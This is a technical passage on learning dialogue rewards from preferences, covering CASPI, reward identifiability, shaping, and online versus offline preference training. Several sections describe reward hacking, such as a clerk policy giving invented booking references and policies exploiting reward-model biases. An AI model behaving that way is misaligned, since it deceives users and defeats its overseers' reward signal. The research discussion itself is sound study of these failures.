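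Under the identity link, training may not find the right values even with enough variation. Huang, Weng and Lin (2006), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multi-class Probability Estimates*, analysed the same formula for teams and found that its error function may have several local minima. They prove that there is a single best solution in only two cases: when each side is one player, and when every match involves all the players. With noisy verdicts, two training runs on the same comparisons could therefore produce different turn values.

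Real logs contain far more than four kinds of turn. If each of the roughly 57,000 clerk replies in the MultiWOZ training set had its own independent reward, more than 48,000 of those rewards could still be chosen freely even if we knew the exact totals for all 8,438 dialogues. A neural network narrows the possible rewards by giving similar rewards to similar turns, and this is the best reply to the objection that dialogues vary too little. But the division of credit then depends partly on which turns the network treats as similar, which the comparisons don't determine.

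### Dialogues of different lengths and comparisons within one context

Matching dialogues by length, as CASPI does, removes some of the variation between them. Suppose the log contains only four-turn dialogues with one goodbye each. Because the lengths are equal, adding a constant to every turn's reward doesn't change the preference probabilities under the exponential link. Some changes to the rewards now have no effect under the identity link either. For example, adding 0.03 to the rewards for requests, offers and bookings and subtracting 0.09 from the reward for the goodbye leaves every dialogue's total unchanged.

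A varied set of five-turn dialogues solves this for the identity link, even if the learner compares them only with one another, because the same change would raise each total by 0.03 and so alter the ratios. With the exponential link, the learner needs comparisons between dialogues of different lengths to fix the shared constant, and even those do not determine the goodbye's reward.

The constant matters once a policy can influence how long a conversation lasts. In the delivery example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes the vehicle avoid its destination, yet it would not change the results of comparing equally long clips. Knox and colleagues found that the sum model performed "catastrophically poorly" in such tasks unless they treated a finished trajectory as continuing with empty steps worth zero, which allows short and long trajectories to be compared. CASPI has a further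 problem because its sigmoid makes every reward positive, so a pointless extra question always raises the total. If judges preferred the shorter of two otherwise identical dialogues, the network could fit that preference only by changing the rewards of other turns.

Under the exponential link, comparisons within one context determine its rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between contexts. For example, if judges see only alternative replies to the tourist's first message and prefer asking for the day to listing every train, their choices can be used to estimate the difference in reward between these two replies. Adding 5 to both rewards would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons can't establish whether asking for the day has a higher reward than saying goodbye three turns later. The same applies to whole dialogues if judges compare only those with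 the same goal. Under the identity link, the rewards in each context can instead be multiplied by a separate positive constant without changing the predicted choices. Under either link, the rewards can still be used to choose between replies in one situation, but it is unsafe to add up rewards from different situations or use them as relative weights.

### Moving reward between turns without changing any total

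Even unlimited comparisons of varied dialogues leave one kind of ambiguity. Take the four learned rewards for the train booking, move 0.1 from the offer to the question before it, and make the same change throughout the log. Any reply that leads to a situation where the day is known and no offer has been made gains 0.1, and the next reply loses 0.1:

| Turn | Learned reward | After the move |
|---|---|---|
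| 1: asks for the day | 0.0614 | 0.1614 |
| 2: offers a train | 0.1298 | 0.0298 |
| 3: confirms the booking | 0.2295 | 0.2295 |
| 4: says goodbye | 0.0249 | 0.0249 |
| Total | 0.4456 | 0.4456 |

The offer's reward was about twice the question's, but now the question's reward is more than five times the offer's. Every dialogue's total reward is unchanged, so comparing whole dialogues cannot distinguish the two versions under either link.

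This is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each situation and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation and Φ is zero once the dialogue has ended. In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is 0.1 when the day is known and 0 otherwise, until the offer resets it. Summed over a dialogue, the potentials cancel except for the one at the start. CASPI's network doesn't receive the next situation as an input, so it can make such a move only where the current situation and the reply predict what comes next.

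*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains given the exponential link and unlimited comparisons of all possible complete trajectories. These comparisons determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential at every starting situation, but do not constrain it in situations that can never arise. A log contains much less data, so its comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined.

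Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so the ambiguity is harmless if training finds the policy with the highest total reward. It does matter if someone reads the rewards as the worth of each turn, if training weights each reply by its own reward alone, or if the discount changes between fitting the rewards and training the policy. CASPI, for example, fits undiscounted totals and then trains its policy on discounted ones. At γ = 0.9, gaining 0.1 on one turn and losing it on the next leaves a net gain of 0.01, so the policy has a slight incentive to pass through that situation.

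Comparing fragments of dialogues would remove the ambiguity in principle. If a judge compared openings that end just after the question, the total would include the extra 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments of every length, including single turns and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible turn. But their proof assumes that judges add up the rewards inside the fragment, and people are likely to judge an unfinished conversation partly by how they expect it to continue. Comparing whole dialogues largely avoids that problem, but then reward can be shifted between turns without changing the total.

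### Reward and advantage

The advantage of a reply is the total reward expected from that reply onward, minus the average for replies in the same situation. Suppose a correct booking earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any. After the tourist's first message, the clerk can ask for the day, which leads to a correct booking 90% of the time, or guess it, which does so 10% of the time. Both replies have a reward of 0. If clerks ask three times out of four and guess otherwise, the average expected reward is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Asking then has an advantage of 0.2 and guessing an advantage of −0.6. The later reply that makes the booking has a reward of 1, but nearly every clerk would make the booking once the tourist had agreed, so its advantage is close to 0.

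Regret uses a stricter version, the optimal advantage, which compares each reply with the best one available. Here, asking scores 0 and guessing scores −0.8. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people judge by regret, a network trained on sums will learn optimal advantages. The training loss only requires numbers whose sums explain the verdicts, whether those numbers are rewards or advantages.

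If chance plays no part, the optimal advantage equals R(s, a, s′) + V(s′) − V(s), where R is the reward and V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a situation. This is the shaping formula with V as the potential. If V is also the same at the start of every dialogue, comparisons of complete dialogues can't distinguish the reward from the advantage.

Mistaking optimal advantages for rewards often does little damage. When the advantages are exact, the best reply in every situation has a value of 0, so a policy can pick the reply with the highest value, and the discount factor makes no difference. Learned values are only approximate, but when Knox and colleagues compared picking the highest value with treating the values as rewards in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, the results differed in only 75.

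In 73 of those 75, the direction of the difference matched a prediction based on loops, which are paths that return to the same situation. If the values along some loop add up to a positive total, a policy that treats them as rewards can gain by repeating the loop forever. CASPI's rewards are positive, so every loop has a positive total. A clerk that kept asking "anything else?" would keep earning reward if it could prolong the conversation, but it can't in a fixed log.

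The advantage reading would also justify a common practice in training chat assistants. For systems such as ChatGPT and Sparrow in 2022, developers learned a reward from comparisons of single replies and then maximised it one reply at a time, ignoring later turns. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify when maximising a reward in a multi-turn conversation, but it is correct for an optimal advantage, which already includes the later consequences of each reply.

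CASPI's automatic labels are more naturally read as rewards, since the score involves no comparison with other possible replies. Human verdicts could reflect rewards, advantages or a mixture.

### What disagreement among judges reveals

In the counting example, the size of each reward came from how often judges disagreed. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal less. Their ranking of the dialogues, C, B, A, D, would show that a request and a booking are each worth more than nothing and that an offer is worth more than a request, but not that a booking is worth more than an offer. Adding a fifth dialogue with two offers and no booking would show whether a booking is worth more, but not how much more.

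When outcomes are uncertain, the best policy can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't record. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. A consistent judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average if the prize is 9 and +0.5 if it is 11.

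Inferring reward sizes from judges' disagreement works only if the disagreement follows the assumed curve. Judges may agree about an obvious failure even when the difference in reward is small, and disagree about two good dialogues because they value politeness differently. The Bradley-Terry model also treats verdicts as independent once the strengths are fixed, although one strict judge may influence hundreds of labels. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly. CASPI avoids the problem because a formula computes its soft labels, so the reward sizes come from the scoring rule rather than from judges' disagreement.

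### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also drop the noise formula and keep all the reward functions that agree with the verdicts. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, turn each comparison into one inequality:

R(loser) − R(winner) ≤ ε

Each turn's reward lies between −1 and 1, and ε sets how far a reward function may contradict a verdict. The totals are sums of these rewards, so the inequalities are linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search the set efficiently. It can also find the lowest and highest reward the set allows for any given turn.

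With ε = 0 and the consistent ranking C, B, A, D, the set contains every reward function in which requests and bookings are worth at least 0 and offers are worth at least as much as requests. The goodbye can have any value from −1 to 1. The method still assumes that rewards add up over turns, so it can't separate turns that the dialogues don't separate, but it shows the uncertainty.

The set also contains the useless solution in which every reward is 0. To exclude it, Kim and colleagues suggest requiring the winner to lead by a margin, or choosing the reward function that best separates expert behaviour from random behaviour. Contradictory verdicts instead require loosening the inequalities. If one judge prefers A to D and another prefers D to A, then ε = 0 forces the booking's value to be exactly 0. To allow its true value of 0.4, ε must rise to 0.4, which weakens every other inequality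 too, so a few careless verdicts can make the set too wide to be useful.

When judges are consistent, the linear program can beat a fitted preference model. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three replies, in which judges always prefer the third to the second and the second to the first. If comparisons of the first two outnumber comparisons of the last two by more than about 40 to 1, and the rewards have a limited range, the fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the second reply highest because it uses up the available range on the more common comparison. The linear program needs only one comparison of the second and third replies to order them correctly. In simulations with ten situations, two actions and a perfectly consistent judge, its error also fell faster than the fitted model's as comparisons were added.

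The researchers also bound the error on new comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound implies with 95% confidence that a reward function in the set contradicts a new verdict by ε or more at most 3.9% of the time. However, the proof assumes the reward function is fixed in advance, and one chosen because it fits the data can contradict new verdicts more often. The bound also covers only verdicts on whole trajectories, and comparisons alone do not guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal. The method has not been scaled to dialogue. It works best with a separate reward for each situation and action, or a simple formula for these rewards, and the researchers leave neural networks to future work.

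### What "causal" can mean in CASPI

The training data does not measure intentions, although Ramachandran and colleagues call their method "pairwise causal reward learning" and describe the reward as "causally reasoned on the intention of the human demonstrator". The labels come from what a dialogue achieved and how closely its wording matches the log, and a clerk's reasons for a reply affect neither.

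The reward can also be read more strongly, as a measure of what a reply causes, but this holds only for effects on the scoring program. In CASPI, partly trained models produce alternatives to the clerk's replies, which the researchers call counterfactual examples, and a program scores the altered dialogue. If replacing the third reply removes the booking reference, Success falls, and the change of reply caused that fall. The logged user can't react to a changed reply, so the score leaves out any effect that works through the user, including the main benefit of asking for the day.

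Even the effect on the score is hard to assign to a single reply. The models replace all the clerk's replies in a dialogue, so two versions usually differ in several places, and the network has to infer which difference affected the score. The network also compares dialogues with different goals. Some MultiWOZ goals include a request that the database can't satisfy, and a good clerk has to say so. If those dialogues score lower on average, that reply may get a low reward even though it was the best one available.

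Giving the network the goal and the belief state helps because it can then learn that apologies are associated with harder tasks. This removes the bias only if those inputs record everything that affects both the reply and the score, and Ramachandran and colleagues say that the belief state doesn't capture the true state of the conversation. Their direct evidence that the rewards track each turn's contribution is an interpretation of the four reward values in the train-booking dialogue. Testing the causal claim would mean randomly varying one reply in the same situation, letting users respond freely, and comparing the outcomes.

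## How online and offline preference learning differ

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and move simulated robots. These agents could try something new at any time and then get a person's judgment of it, which a fixed log does not allow.

### The online loop

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the game or simulator and learns to earn more of the reward predicted by the current reward model. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then learns from the updated model's predictions.

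The reward model consists of three networks, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the ones on which the networks disagree most for labelling. It collects comparisons fastest at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons halves by the time the policy has taken two million steps. In the Atari games, the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels have enough influence when the policy's behaviour has changed.

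Fresh comparisons matter because training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including some responses that it overrates. Suppose that in a log of train bookings, every reference number follows a real booking. A reward model can learn from this log that giving a reference number is good without learning that the number must be real. A policy that gives made-up reference numbers would then receive the full reward for a booking.

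In an online loop, the invented numbers soon appear in the comparisons. If the reward model rates a dialogue with an invented number as highly as one with a real booking, it gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. When a judge picks the real booking, the exponential link gives the reward update a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for a pair that the model already predicts correctly with 95% confidence. The errors that the policy exploits therefore produce some of the largest corrections. This works only if the judge can check the reference number, because otherwise the judge would choose between the two dialogues at random.

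### Comparisons gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested the value of fresh comparisons by collecting every comparison at the start of training, when the clips show an untrained policy. The policy kept playing the game and learning from the results, but none of its later behaviour was labelled. They used about as many labels as the full method, and a program derived the labels from the game's true reward, so neither a shortage of labels nor human error explains the result.

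The resulting policies performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept returning the ball in very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The researchers attribute this to the policy encountering different situations as it learns. A reward model trained only on the early situations captures just part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the model apparently captured the penalty for missing the ball. An untrained player misses constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips show many misses and few points scored.

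*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* concludes that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with training, which is impossible for any method based on a fixed log. But the paper's early clips came from a policy that had learned nothing, while the clerks in a dialogue log are mostly competent. A closer parallel would be a reward model trained on recordings of good Pong players. Its training data would include plenty of scoring, but perhaps too few of the blunders that a half-trained policy makes.

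### What "offline" leaves fixed

Researchers use "offline" for several arrangements. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines a fully offline setting in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectories and stored preferences between some pairs of them, but cannot try its policy. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) also uses a fixed set of trajectories, but its method, OPRL, can still ask a person for new labels. We can distinguish such arrangements by asking what judges compare, when the labels arrive, and whether the policy can act and see the result.

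| Method | What judges compare | Labels | Can the policy act and see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop of Christiano and colleagues | New clips throughout training | New throughout training | Yes |
| The same loop without later queries | Clips from the start of training | Fixed after the start | Yes |
| OPRL | Segments of a fixed log | Requested while the reward model trains | No |
| Fully offline setting of Kang and colleagues | A fixed log | Fixed | No |
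| CASPI | Logged dialogues with models' replies in place of the clerk's | Computed by a scoring program | No |

The Pong experiment was offline only in its labels, because its policy could still play as many games as it needed. That is how it learned to keep a rally going endlessly. A policy trained entirely on a log can't learn such a trick by trial and error, but it may still learn to give replies that the reward model overrates, and nobody will see the consequences until real users talk to it.

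CASPI is less restricted than the fully offline setting in one respect, because a program computes its labels and can score dialogues containing replies that no clerk wrote. In principle, a developer could score new dialogues as the policy changes and refit the reward model, much as in the online loop. But the user's messages would still come from the log, so no number of new labels would reveal that a policy had stopped asking for the day of travel.

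### Fresh replies and fresh labels for language models

The effects of new behaviour and new labels are easier to separate with language models. Much of their training involves one reply to one prompt, so no user has to react, and producing a new reply takes only computing time. In this research, "online" often means that the model being trained writes new replies and a fixed reward model or answer checker judges them, with no new labels from people. Apart from the use of checkers, the same arrangement failed in Pong, but it often works well for language models.

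Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. In the offline version, the original model wrote all the replies before training began. In the others, an updated copy of the model wrote them, and the researchers refreshed the copy after a set number of training steps. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the results were:

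| Source of the replies | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% |
| Original model only | 53.7% |
| Copy refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% |
| Copy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% |
| Copy refreshed at every step | 58.7% |

The three online versions perform about equally well, given standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, and all beat the offline one. A checker compared each final answer with a known solution, which left little room for exploiting a faulty reward, so most of the gain here must come from training the model on the kinds of replies it currently writes. For open-ended requests, where a reward model chose the better reply, the AlpacaEval win rate was 53.2% offline and 83.1% online. The online model's replies also grew longer because the reward model scored longer replies higher, although the benchmark adjusts for length.

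*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, reports the opposite result. Offline DPO reached a gain of about 0.6 and kept it, while online DPO with the same reward model never moved more than 0.2 from its starting level. The paper attributes the weak online result to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's biases as its own replies change. In the offline version, the reward model scored the replies only once, so the policy had no further chance to exploit it.

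Whether fresh replies help therefore depends on how reliably the judge labels them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) varied this reliability in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They gave offline DPO and an iterative version the same initial comparisons, labelled by a simulated judge. The iterative version fitted a separate preference model to these comparisons and used it to label new replies over three rounds. With uncorrupted labels, the average win rate was 63.3% offline and 72.7% with iteration. When they flipped 45% of the labels, the offline methods scored between 37% and 40%. The iterative policy fell to 19.3% after one round, 12.8% after two and 11.3% after three, as each round trained it further on the preference model's mistakes.

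Their experiment also suggests that offline training can gain some of the online advantage without generating new replies. DPO ranks replies using the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate preference model on the same data and used its predicted probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, about halfway between the rates for offline and iterative training. The models were small, with 2.8 billion parameters, and the pairs compared single replies, but the result supports CASPI's decision to train a separate reward network before the policy.

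None of these experiments refreshed the labels as Christiano and colleagues did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the nearest recent equivalent. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote new replies, a large reward model compared them in place of human judges, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model on the comparisons. After the first round, the large model's average scores fell below zero for policies that had moved far from the starting model. In the final round, policies that had moved equally far kept positive scores. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained.

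In that study, how well online training corrected its own errors depended on which comparisons were kept and how each round began. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones, whereas the Atari reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000. The safest way to begin each round was to restart the policy from the original model. A policy that continued training often failed to recover from its earlier exploitation, even when the reward model had improved. The policy in these tests had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may recover more easily.

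*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner limited to comparisons of the starting policy's replies needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error it will tolerate, so halving the error takes four times as many. If the learner can compare its current policy's replies instead, and each batch is large enough, reducing the error further takes exponentially fewer comparisons.

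Poor coverage may not fully explain the gap between online and offline learning in practice. Two papers interpret experiments published by Tang and colleagues in 2024 differently. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) attributes the online advantage largely to better coverage by the current policy's replies, while *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that the coverage and quality of the offline data can't convincingly explain it. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* also reports that the offline policies were better at telling which of two replies was preferred but wrote worse replies. A reward network's accuracy at ranking logged dialogues is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained with that network will write good replies.

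### Choosing which parts of a log to label

OPRL shows how much a learner can do when the trajectories are fixed but a judge is still available. Shin and colleagues designed it for recorded movements of robots and other simulated agents. It has four steps:

1. A judge compares a few randomly chosen pairs of segments from the log, and an ensemble of reward networks, seven by default, trains on the answers. The networks differ because each starts from different random parameters.
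2. Every network predicts the winner of many further pairs. If a share p of the networks picks the first segment, the disagreement is p(1 − p). A split of four to three gives 0.245, a split of six to one gives 0.122, and a unanimous vote gives 0. The judge labels the pair with the most disagreement, the networks train again, and the step repeats.
3. The learned reward function assigns a reward to every step in the log, including all the segments that nobody judged.
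4. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the log with these rewards.

One of Shin and colleagues' tests, Maze2D-Umaze, uses a log of a million steps in which a ball travels between random points in a small maze. The task is to bring the ball to one particular place. A program with access to the true reward acted as the judge, labelling five random pairs and then one more in each round. They report that 15 comparisons were enough to approach the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. After five rounds, the policy had already closed 93.5% of the performance gap between a random policy and that benchmark, compared with 78.2% when OPRL chose the pairs at random.

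The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is weaker than these averages suggest, because each comes from only three runs. With an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, the advantage fell from 15.3 points to 6.7 in this maze and from 14.8 to 0.8 in a larger one. Random choice did better in a traffic simulation. There is stronger evidence that a few labels can be enough to learn a simple reward, such as closeness to a point in a maze. The reward for a reply in a dialogue depends on far more than a position and a speed, so we can't infer from the figure of 15 comparisons how many a dialogue system would need.

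Disagreement may also be a poor guide in a dialogue log where most conversations succeed. If two dialogues are almost equally good, each network may favor one only slightly, and the networks can split four to three even though training on the judge's answer would improve them little. Shin and colleagues also tried information gain, which is low for pairs where every individual network is uncertain. It did better than disagreement in some tasks and worse in others.

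One log can serve several purposes because preference labels can be added after it is recorded. OPRL learned to make a ball circle a maze counter-clockwise from a log of short trips between points, although no recorded trip was a complete circle. Six volunteers each taught it this behaviour. Similarly, judges could compare segments of a dialogue log first for success and later for brevity, but the log would have to contain brief replies and users' responses to them.

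### Training with a reward that says nothing

Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether their tasks needed a learned reward at all. They took standard logs for offline reinforcement learning and replaced the true reward of every step with zero, or with the average reward over the whole log. Neither replacement tells the learner which steps were good. These are some of the resulting scores, measured by the true reward:

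| Log | What it contains | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | Trips between random points | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Maze2D-Medium | The same in a larger maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | A one-legged robot under several policies | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Hopper-expert | The same robot under an expert policy | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | A two-legged robot under an expert policy | 468 | 511 | 493 |

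Training with uninformative rewards did barely better than a random policy in one maze and worse in the other. A random policy scores 50 in the first maze and 45 in the second. For the robots, a constant reward did slightly better than the true reward, and even zero reward often did nearly as well.

The algorithm behind these scores, advantage-weighted regression, shows why. It copies the recorded actions but weights each one by

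exp((Rₜ − V(sₜ)) / β)

where Rₜ is the total reward from that step to the end of the recording, V(sₜ) is the average such total for the same situation, and β controls how much the weights vary. If all rewards are zero, Rₜ and V(sₜ) are zero too, every weight is 1, and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning. Copying works well if the log shows an expert doing the right task. It fails in the mazes because the recorded ball was heading somewhere else.

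A constant reward favours long recordings. Suppose every turn in a dialogue log earns 0.1 and that, from the same opening message, half the dialogues last four turns and half last eight. The totals are 0.4 and 0.8, with an average of 0.6. With β = 1, the first replies in the long dialogues get a weight of 1.22 and those in the short ones 0.82, so the policy copies the long dialogues about one and a half times as strongly. Recordings of the Hopper robot end when it falls over, so a constant reward favours staying upright, which is much of the task. This probably explains why the constant reward beat zero reward on both Hopper logs, while the two scored almost the same on HalfCheetah, whose recordings all have the same length.

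The two expert rows are weaker evidence than they appear. With the true reward, the same algorithm scored 4,096 on a HalfCheetah log from a mediocre policy but only 468 on the expert log, so something other than the reward limited its score. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) support the conclusion more firmly in a larger study, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms and several kinds of wrong reward, including the true reward with its sign reversed. On the expert logs for HalfCheetah and a walking robot, all five algorithms reached expert-level performance with every wrong reward.

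In their explanation, offline algorithms discourage a policy from entering situations that the log doesn't contain. In an expert log, every way of staying inside the recorded situations is a good one, so the reward has almost no effect on how well the policy performs. When policies of different quality produced the log, some ways of staying inside it are bad, and Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did worse than the true reward on such logs. Shin and colleagues got a different result on Hopper-medium-replay, but they used another algorithm and only three runs, so it isn't safe to assume from that row that a bad reward does little harm with mixed logs.

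### Logs of competent clerks

Like the expert logs, a dialogue log from trained human agents mostly records good outcomes. A policy that imitates it may therefore score well even when the learned reward is uninformative or wrong. To credit the reward with an improvement, a developer has to compare the result with those from training the same policy on the same log with zero reward and with a constant reward. Zhou and colleagues made a similar check in their simulated shop by moving the credit onto random turns. In dialogue, a third control could give each turn the learned reward of another turn chosen at random, which would keep the range of the rewards but remove their connection to the turns.

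Human clerks, however, differ from a single expert policy because they have different habits and some leave tasks unfinished. Li and colleagues point out that tolerance of wrong rewards can disappear even with an expert, if the expert occasionally acts badly. If clerks confirm the wrong day in 2% of bookings, a policy that copies them will make the same mistake about 2% of the time. But training with a reward function that wrongly scores those confirmations higher can make them far more common, and staying close to the log won't prevent this, because the log contains them.

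Logs of competent conversations also make the reward harder to learn, because they contain few failures and little of the variation needed to distinguish one kind of turn from another. More varied logs help with this, but Li and colleagues found that they also made policies more sensitive to errors in the reward. CASPI trains its reward network on altered dialogues that include failures, but keeps those dialogues out of the conversations that the policy imitates.

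## Obtaining comparable dialogues and labels from a fixed log

A comparison needs two dialogues, but a log usually contains only one reply to each situation. The clerk in the train booking asked for the day of travel, so the log doesn't show what would have followed a different reply. Logged dialogues are also hard to compare with one another, because their users have different goals and, if the clerks are competent, their outcomes are similar. CASPI instead uses partly trained models to answer the logged users, and compares the results.

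### Replies from half-trained models

Ramachandran and colleagues build their comparisons in five steps:

1. They split the training dialogues ten times into a part for training and a held-out part. Each split is a fold.
2. For each fold, they train a separate model to imitate the clerks in the training part. They use DAMD, a small dialogue model with no pretraining.
3. After every epoch, or full pass through the training part, the model replies to the users in the held-out dialogues.
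4. A program computes the score M of each resulting dialogue and stores the two together.
5. When all ten models have finished training, the reward network learns from pairs drawn from this store.

The store contains generated dialogues, in which a model's replies replace the clerk's. If each of the 8,438 training dialogues falls in exactly one held-out part, each epoch adds 8,438 generated dialogues, or about 169,000 over 20 epochs.

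The models reply only to held-out dialogues because a model can memorise the ones it trains on. A model trained on the rail booking dialogue might eventually repeat the clerk's replies word for word, leaving nothing to compare. Using ten models also adds variety, since models trained on different dialogues make different mistakes.

The unfinished models are the unusual part of the method. Suppose one of them replies to the tourist at three stages of its training:

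| Stage | Replies | Result | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Asks four times whether the user needs anything else | Fails Inform and Success, BLEU 5 | 5 |
| Middle | Asks for the day and offers the right train, but gives no booking reference | Passes Inform only, BLEU 15 | 65 |
| Late | Does what the clerk did in slightly different words | Passes both, BLEU 20 | 120 |

The late version gets a soft label of 0.65 against the middle one, which differs mainly in the booking reference. The middle version gets 0.93 against the early one, which never offered a train. If all the replies came from fully trained models, most versions would resemble the late one and the comparisons would be near-ties. Random replies would almost all fail, which would also leave little to compare.

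Ramachandran and colleagues call the predictions of a still-learning policy "a good curriculum" for exploring possible replies. They borrow the reasoning from online reinforcement learning, where expert demonstrations can keep a learner close to behaviour that earns some reward. As the models improve, their mistakes become more like those of a nearly competent system, which are the most important ones for a reward function to recognise. The argument is plausible but untested, because the researchers do not compare their method with one that uses only fully trained models.

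CASPI also loses some of this contrast through the way it draws pairs. If it draws two generated dialogues at random, the chance that both are versions of the same logged dialogue is less than 1 in 8,400. Matching them by length raises the chance, but most pairs still involve different goals, so their labels partly reflect how hard each task was. Pairing different versions of the same dialogue more often would reduce this effect without extra work.

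### What stays as logged

CASPI's models predict an action for each state in the held-out dialogues, so the user's goal and messages stay as logged. The patent application for the method, *Systems And Methods For Safe Policy Improvement For Task Oriented Dialogues* (Ramachandran, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), likewise describes generating the new dialogues from the held-out data.

The conference paper defines the model's input as the belief state, the user's latest message and the system's previous reply, but does not specify whether the clerk or the model wrote that reply. If the clerk wrote it, a mistake by the model at turn 2 cannot affect its reply at turn 3. If the model wrote it, the history can become incoherent, because the user may accept a train that the model never offered.

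Either way, the user does not react to the change. Here is what that would do to four altered replies in the train booking:

| Altered reply | Next logged message | What a real tourist might do | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: lists every train to Broxbourne | Gives the day | Give up, or pick a train on the wrong day | Lower BLEU only |
| Turn 2: asks whether morning or afternoon is better | Accepts an offer that nobody made | Answer, then accept an offer | Fails Inform unless the model offers a suitable train later |
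| Turn 2: offers a train at 8:30 | Accepts it | Object that it leaves before nine | Fails Inform unless the model corrects itself unprompted |
| Turn 3: double-checks the day before booking | Thanks the clerk and leaves | Confirm, then get the tickets | Fails Success |

The scores here barely penalise the first reply, which could ruin a real conversation, while the other three can lose the whole booking even though they would be harmless or easy to repair in practice. A reward network trained on these scores will tend to undervalue questions and penalise any reply that delays the booking, even when the delay would prevent an error.

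Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call this problem policy mismatch. In their example, a system asks which part of town the user wants to eat in, but the logged user answers that an expensive place would be great, because the clerk in the original dialogue had asked about price. To measure the effect, they trained a language model to play the user. The model tracks which parts of the user's goal remain unfinished and responds to the system's latest message.

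One dialogue system, MTTOD, had a Success rate of 85.4% with logged users and 91.0% with the simulated user. MTTOD ranked first with logged users, but another system, UBAR, ranked first with the simulated user. Training the user model and the dialogue system together to reach the goal raised Inform and Success to nearly 98%.

Part of that last rise may come from the user model learning to be easy to serve, because its reward depended on the system's success. The 5.6-point difference for MTTOD is better evidence that fixed messages lower the score, although a simulated user may also be more patient than a real one.

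Cheng and colleagues also found that 4,686 of MTTOD's 7,372 replies had a BLEU score below 1, although the average was 19.47. They take this as a sign of policy mismatch. However, standard BLEU is close to zero for any reply that shares no run of four words with the clerk's, so a short, sensible reply can score that low too. Either way, the BLEU part of CASPI's M will often penalise a reply merely for being different.

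### Writing a new continuation

A developer can avoid fixed user messages by having a language model write the rest of the conversation. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, start from a logged dialogue and proceed as follows:

1. A language model reads the complete dialogue, picks out a reply by the agent that could have been better, and writes an alternative.
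2. A second model continues the conversation from that point, writing the messages of both sides.
3. A third step gives the new dialogue a reward. A language model receives a description of the task, some logged dialogues with their rewards, and the new dialogue to score.
4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on the logged and new dialogues together.

The first step relies on hindsight, because it is easier to see how a reply could have been better after reading the user's reaction. But this also lets the model use information that the agent didn't have. In the train booking, the model's input includes the tourist's later request for Sunday, so the model could replace the question about the day with an immediate offer of a Sunday train. The new conversation would be short and successful, but it would teach the agent to guess the day.

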